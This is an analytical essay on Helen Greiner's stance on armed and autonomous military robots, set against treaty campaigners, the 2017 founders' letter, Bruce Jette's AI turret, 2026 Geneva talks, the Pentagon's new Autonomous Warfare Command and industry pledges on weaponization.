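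Greiner probably wanted robots to keep moving and sensing when an enemy jammed them, and probably had not changed her mind about firing weapons. She neither contradicted nor repeated her earlier rule in her 2019 remarks, but her argument about communications applies to firing as much as to driving. If a robot can't fire without a communications link, an enemy can disarm it by jamming that link. If the Army accepts autonomy as the answer to jamming, it will need a reason not to extend that autonomy to firing.

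"Shoot second" is part of that reason, because a robot alone in a building endangers only itself by holding fire. That argument doesn't apply when soldiers outside are relying on the gun. The only reason to hold fire then would be a conviction that machines shouldn't decide who dies, and that conviction would have to outweigh the risk to the squad.

Other people have built weapons that can attack without a data link to an operator. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) describes Libyan forces sending explosive, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones after suspected supporters of the rebel commander Khalifa Haftar in March 2020. A UN report found that the drones were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. That finding does not by itself establish that a drone killed anyone while out of contact.

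Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the drone software company Shield AI, spoke in Columbus the day after Greiner. In Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, his interviewer says the company's Hivemind software lets drones operate without GPS or a human in the loop, and mentions its use in Ukraine and Gaza. "Operate" could mean flying and searching, or it could include attacking, and Greiner's "more autonomous" is ambiguous in the same way.

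### When the machine points and the human approves

With a working link, the robot in the building would satisfy Greiner's rule, because the operator would decide whether to fire. But the software would already have done much of the choosing. Under the heading "Cognitive load reducing behaviors", Greiner recommended software to "automatically cue potential items of interest" and turrets that track automatically. She also listed automatic loading and "turret by wire", in which electrical signals replace a mechanical linkage, so that a computer can turn the turret as easily as a person can. A robot with these features could find someone, keep its gun on him and reload without help. It would still be a remotely operated weapon only because a person selects the target and sends the command to fire.

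The aids address the overload that Singer had described, since an operator with too much to watch may miss a gunman whom software would catch. But if five people are in the room and the screen shows a box around one of them, with the gun already aimed at him, the operator's question changes from whether to shoot anybody to whether there is any reason not to shoot this man. The operator also pays less attention to the other four, one of whom may be a child standing behind the man.

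Experiments outside the military have found both of the errors that this invites. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. These participants missed events when the aid failed to alert them, and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, entirely accurate instruments. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Flying a simulator differs from identifying targets through a gun camera, but the crew of the Vincennes made a similar mistake in combat.

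Puscas treats over-trust and under-trust as inherent risks of working with autonomous systems, and argues that machine learning makes both worse. An operator who has seen too many false alarms may ignore a correct warning that the figure is a civilian. Training helps, and so can displays that explain how the software reached its conclusion, but Puscas warns that those displays add complexity and can weaken human control. Puscas also notes that a weapon is not autonomous as such if its software identifies a target and leaves the decision to a person. The robot in the building would therefore fall outside most rules on autonomous weapons, however heavily its operator relied on the software.

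A human check can still catch mistakes. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an expert on the war recalled cases in which recognition software had misclassified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, and the people who noticed concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. The expert said they kept a human in charge more for safety than for ethical reasons. The safety reason would no longer apply if the software made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Greiner's remark about common sense is also about safety, whereas the objection about dehumanization in Lester's article would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

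The best remedy for over-reliance in her slides is the time that a robot gains by shooting second. An operator in no personal danger can use that time to look again at the people without boxes. A commander's approval also helps, provided the commander sees the plain video and has a chance to disagree. A commander who sees only the picture with the box around the man is likely to make the same mistake as the operator.

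### After August 2019

Greiner may have said more about these subjects in two video interviews. Before her keynote, NDIA's *Robotics keynote speaker talks consumer applications in military areas* announced that she had discussed military uses of commercial technology with Francis Rose on the television program Government Matters. At the August conference, she talked with the editor Vago Muradian for Defense & Aerospace Report's *US Army's Greiner on Changing Role of Autonomy, National Security Concerns* (2019). No transcript of either interview or of the keynote has been found. The latest record found of her views on autonomy in weapons is from August 2019.

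In September 2020 Greiner became chief executive of Tertill, which makes a garden-weeding robot. In Women2Watch's *Helen Greiner, iRobot & Tertill* (2021), she hoped that robots would one day do work that is "either boring or too dangerous for humans". A 2023 conversation with her at the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, was due to cover innovation and how small businesses can enter national security work (DAU, 2023). The advertised topics of p!ng's *Robot Pioneers*, an undated podcast featuring her, include the early PackBot and care for the elderly, but not weapons.

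The most likely source of a later statement is Philip Meissner's *Robotics* (2025), a podcast interview from about December of that year. Its chapter list includes "Robotics, Security & Policy" and "Military Robot Stories", which together last about four minutes.

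## Calls for a ban, calls for greater autonomy, and her place between them up to 2026

Most people who argue in public about autonomous weapons want either a treaty to restrict them or the freedom to build weapons that react faster than a person can. Greiner is not on record asking for either. But either side could quote her selectively as a supporter, because treaty campaigners want something like her reported rule that a human must pull the trigger, and the Pentagon wants capable robots like those in her Army slides.

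### What the campaigners object to

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of advocacy groups, campaigns for a treaty. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2017), the coalition's coordinator described the problem as weapons that, once activated, "would select and attack targets without human control". This objection doesn't apply to the armed robots that Greiner accepts, because a soldier aims and fires their guns from a distance.

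Part of the objection is about dignity. When software picks out somebody to kill, it matches sensor readings to a pattern, and nobody has considered that person before he dies. Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation" on the site that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*. This objection, like the one in Lester's article, doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. But if machines came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, anyone who still held it would have to prefer a human gunner who killed more bystanders. Its supporters also need to say how much the human has to know, because a gunner who shells a map square may have no idea who is in it, and the campaign isn't trying to ban artillery.

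Another objection is that nobody may be answerable for a wrongful killing. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) states this argument in its title. A court can't punish software, and the people involved may each have a reasonable excuse. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example, though it aims to improve the Pentagon's definitions rather than argue for a ban. A commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the swarm hunts for them one by one. If it then attacks in a way that breaks the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the original formation is responsible. Under Greiner's condition, a person would have pulled the trigger on each tank and could answer for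 it, if that person could see enough to judge.

### What the company founders wrote in 2017

In August 2017, a group of robotics and AI company founders wrote to the governments that discuss lethal autonomous weapons at the UN. The Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), the press release accompanying the letter, counted 116 signatories from 26 countries and said they wanted the UN to ban the weapons. *Open Letter to UN*, from UNSW, the Australian university where the organizer Toby Walsh worked, later gave the total as 137 founders from 28 countries. The signatories included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

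The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), does not contain the word "ban". The founders asked governments to find "means to prevent an arms race in these weapons" and to protect civilians. They warned of wars "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", of despots and terrorists turning the weapons on innocent people, and of weapons "hacked to behave in undesirable ways". "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close," they wrote. They ended by imploring governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than the press release. A founder who favored strict regulation over a ban could have signed it without contradicting that view.

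Lester pointed out in the Atlantic that iRobot, Endeavor and CyPhy Works were not among the signatories. Neither the Future of Life Institute's list nor the slightly different one in Stop Killer Robots' *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) includes these companies, Greiner or her two iRobot co-founders. Her absence is very weak evidence of what she thought. Perhaps nobody asked her, or she disliked the wording, or she didn't want to lobby governments that bought her drones. Signing also didn't require a founder to avoid the military altogether. Brian Gerkey signed, and he ran the organization behind the Robot Operating System, whose second version Greiner was urging the Army to use two years later.

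### A missed deadline in Geneva

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a legally binding agreement by 2026, but governments have not agreed to start negotiating one. Their talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went into the convention's November 2026 conference with a proposal to launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but that the wording weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the draft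 still called for delegates to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Governments now have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they haven't settled. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Løvold, who writes for a pro-treaty group, blames both the United States and Russia. The evidence against Russia is more specific, since the refusals on the last night came from Russia, while the United States worked over a longer period to soften the text. Løvold thinks serious governments will now have to pursue a treaty somewhere else. They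 could probably finish one faster without Russia and the United States, but it wouldn't bind either of them.

### Bruce Jette and the cost of waiting

Bruce Jette, the colonel who had accompanied the first PackBots in Afghanistan, was the Army's acquisition chief by 2019, and Greiner was an adviser in his office. That January he told reporters that the Army would lose time to its enemies if AI could not help manage its weapons. BGR's *The US Army Is Working On Autonomous Weapons* quotes his example of an artillery barrage that the Army could shoot down. If a person had to approve every shot, Jette said, "There are not enough men to put in the loop". He also asked for proper policy so that weapons "don't get to fire with no constraints".

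The Next Web's *US Army’s defense of killer robots* (2019) objected that hardly anyone opposes machines that shoot down shells. The Navy began using its automated Phalanx gun against incoming threats in the late 1970s, and Directive 3000.09 already treated supervised defenses against incoming fire more leniently. The dispute is about machines that choose to kill people, and Jette's example doesn't show that the Army needs them.

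Jette went much further in May, a month after Greiner's keynote, when he described a tank turret with an AI system attached. Field (2019), in *Top US Army official*, quotes him: "It hunts for targets and then goes and kills them." In October he said the system could tell a Volkswagen from an infantry fighting vehicle and shoot the latter. "Did you hear me anywhere in there say 'man in the loop?'" he asked. His reason was partly about engineering. He thought a team that built the functions separately would face a thousand interface problems when joining them, so it should build the whole sequence first and then add "breakpoints" and an interface for any safety concerns.

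A breakpoint before the shot would satisfy Greiner's condition, as long as a person had to press something to get past it. But Jette's turret would also work without the breakpoint, so making it fire by itself would only require removing that pause. A gun designed around an operator's command would take more work to convert. The AI researcher Stuart Russell feared that governments would drop requirements for human control "as soon as it's politically convenient to do so". Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute took Jette's remarks as a sign that meaningful human control was unlikely to survive the pressure for speed.

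At least one company's drones already depend on this kind of restraint. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision to attack. An army could change that practice without buying new drones.

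The automatic cueing and tracking in Greiner's slides resemble those of Jette's turret, but his design adds automatic firing. Her phrase "shoot second" also treats waiting as an advantage, whereas Jette counted it as a loss. Both can be right about different machines, since an unmanned robot in a corridor can wait without risking a crew, but a tank with people inside may not survive the delay. There is no record of what she thought of his turret, and her working in his office doesn't show that she shared his opinions.

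Jette and the founders were also describing the same arms race. Jette expected enemy weapons to act too fast for people to keep up, and concluded that the Army's weapons must act as fast. The founders expected everyone to reason this way, which is why they appealed to governments as a group.

### The Pentagon's plans in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. His stated reasons, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, had more to do with adapting quickly and buying in quantity than with the seconds that worried Jette. He said Ukraine had shown the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" and promised career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters". Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous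 Warfare Command* that each military service would set up its own component.

Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a November 30 memo that calls for the Pentagon to name its choice of commander by January 7 and for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing authority if Congress didn't act. The stated mission is building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than you do.

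The remarks and memo passages that Vincent quotes do not address who approves an attack. "Unmanned" also includes drones that a person flies manually, so the command's name is weak evidence that the Pentagon intends to remove people from firing decisions. Just Security interprets current policy as not authorizing any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and says there are no known reports that the military has fielded one. But the Pentagon has not said so directly, and it has projects that could produce such weapons, including an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

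According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft would require weapons to have a way for an operator to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how they selected targets. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a standard that O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, associate with Senator Mark Kelly. This standard is looser than Greiner's condition because a commander can take responsibility for a weapon that picks its own targets and fires without a human pulling the trigger, much as an officer answers for soldiers he can't see.

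### Robot makers disagree about weapons

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to "support others to do so" (Michigan Tech, 2022). In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the six companies warned that "untrustworthy people" could use such machines to threaten others or violate their civil rights. They said they took no issue with "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves (Fortune, 2022). Fortune also notes that Ghost Robotics, which had supplied patrol robots for the Mexican border, didn't sign.

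The companies pledged to keep weapons off a type of robot, whoever might be firing, while Greiner's rule allows the weapon and restricts who fires it. A company bound by the pledge could hardly have built the shotgun robot she showed reporters in 2006, even with a person at the controls. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots welcomed steps by industry but argued that governments still had to write a law to secure meaningful human control. She had a point, since a voluntary promise covers only the companies that make it. By December another company, in China, had shown a robot dog with a machine gun on its back that a drone could drop into place.

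Adam Bry, who runs the American drone maker Skydio, thinks companies shouldn't make such promises. In its 2020 principles, Skydio said it would not put weapons on its drones and would "oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 podcast Bry said he had "gotten some things wrong" here. He confirmed that the Army had tried grenade droppers on Skydio drones and that objections inside the company hadn't stopped it. He thought it was "not our place" to set limits for the military, whose leaders answer to elected officials. He called company red lines "dangerously misguided" because responsible customers obey them, while terrorists and hostile states don't.

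The Chinese robot dog fits that argument. But the argument shows only that a company can't disarm an enemy by refusing to supply its own country's army. It doesn't settle what the army should want. DroneXL adds that Bry's position conveniently removes every constraint on what his company can sell. Bry didn't directly repudiate the older promise to oppose fully autonomous weapons, and a human operator released the grenades in the Army's tests.

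Bry's view resembles Joe Dyer's when he ran iRobot's military division. Dyer said the company would deliver a weapons payload if the military asked, but he also committed to keeping humans in the decision-making process, a choice Bry would leave to the customer. No record shows whether Greiner ever wanted her rule in a sales contract. As an Army adviser she belonged to the institution that Bry thinks should decide, so his objection to company rules would give her no reason to drop her own.

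### The positions side by side

Where the table reads "no statement found", the person or group may still have a view.

| Position | May robots be armed? | Must a human approve each attack? | What happens when the link fails? | Is a treaty needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greiner, 2005–2019 | Yes, if a human pulls the trigger (paraphrase) | Yes, on a literal reading of the 2018 paraphrase | Robots "will be more autonomous"; no statement found on firing | No statement found |
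| Stop Killer Robots | Objects to weapons that select and attack without human control | Wants meaningful human control | No statement found | Yes |
| Founders' letter, 2017 | No statement found on remotely operated robots | No statement found | No statement found | Asks governments to act; the press release asks for a ban |
| Jette, 2019 | Yes | No; wants policy constraints and optional breakpoints | No statement found | No statement found |
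| Pentagon, 2026 | Yes | No; requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The 2023 directive has no outright ban on choosing new targets | The US resisted binding rules in Geneva |
| Companies' pledge, 2022 | Not their general-purpose robots | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |
| Bry, 2026 | The military should decide | No statement found; Skydio's 2020 principles oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons | No statement found | No statement found |

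Greiner shares the campaigners' objection to machines that decide to kill, but she is not known to have endorsed a treaty, and the objection doesn't commit her to one. Someone could fully accept the campaigners' argument about dignity and still expect governments to cheat. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, so inspectors would have to examine software that armies keep secret.

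Like the defense advocates, Greiner wants capable robots to reach soldiers quickly, but no statement has turned up in which she endorses taking the human out of the firing decision. The lack of a clear statement from her matters most on whether a drone may finish an attack after losing its operator's signal, because armies are already deciding this in practice. In June 2025, according to Just Security, Ukrainian operators attacked Russian airfields with drones that could keep flying toward their targets after losing the pilot's signal and detonate on impact. The operators had selected the target groups on their screens. Greiner's 2005 and 2018 statements, as reporters paraphrased them, suggest different answers on whether this is acceptable.
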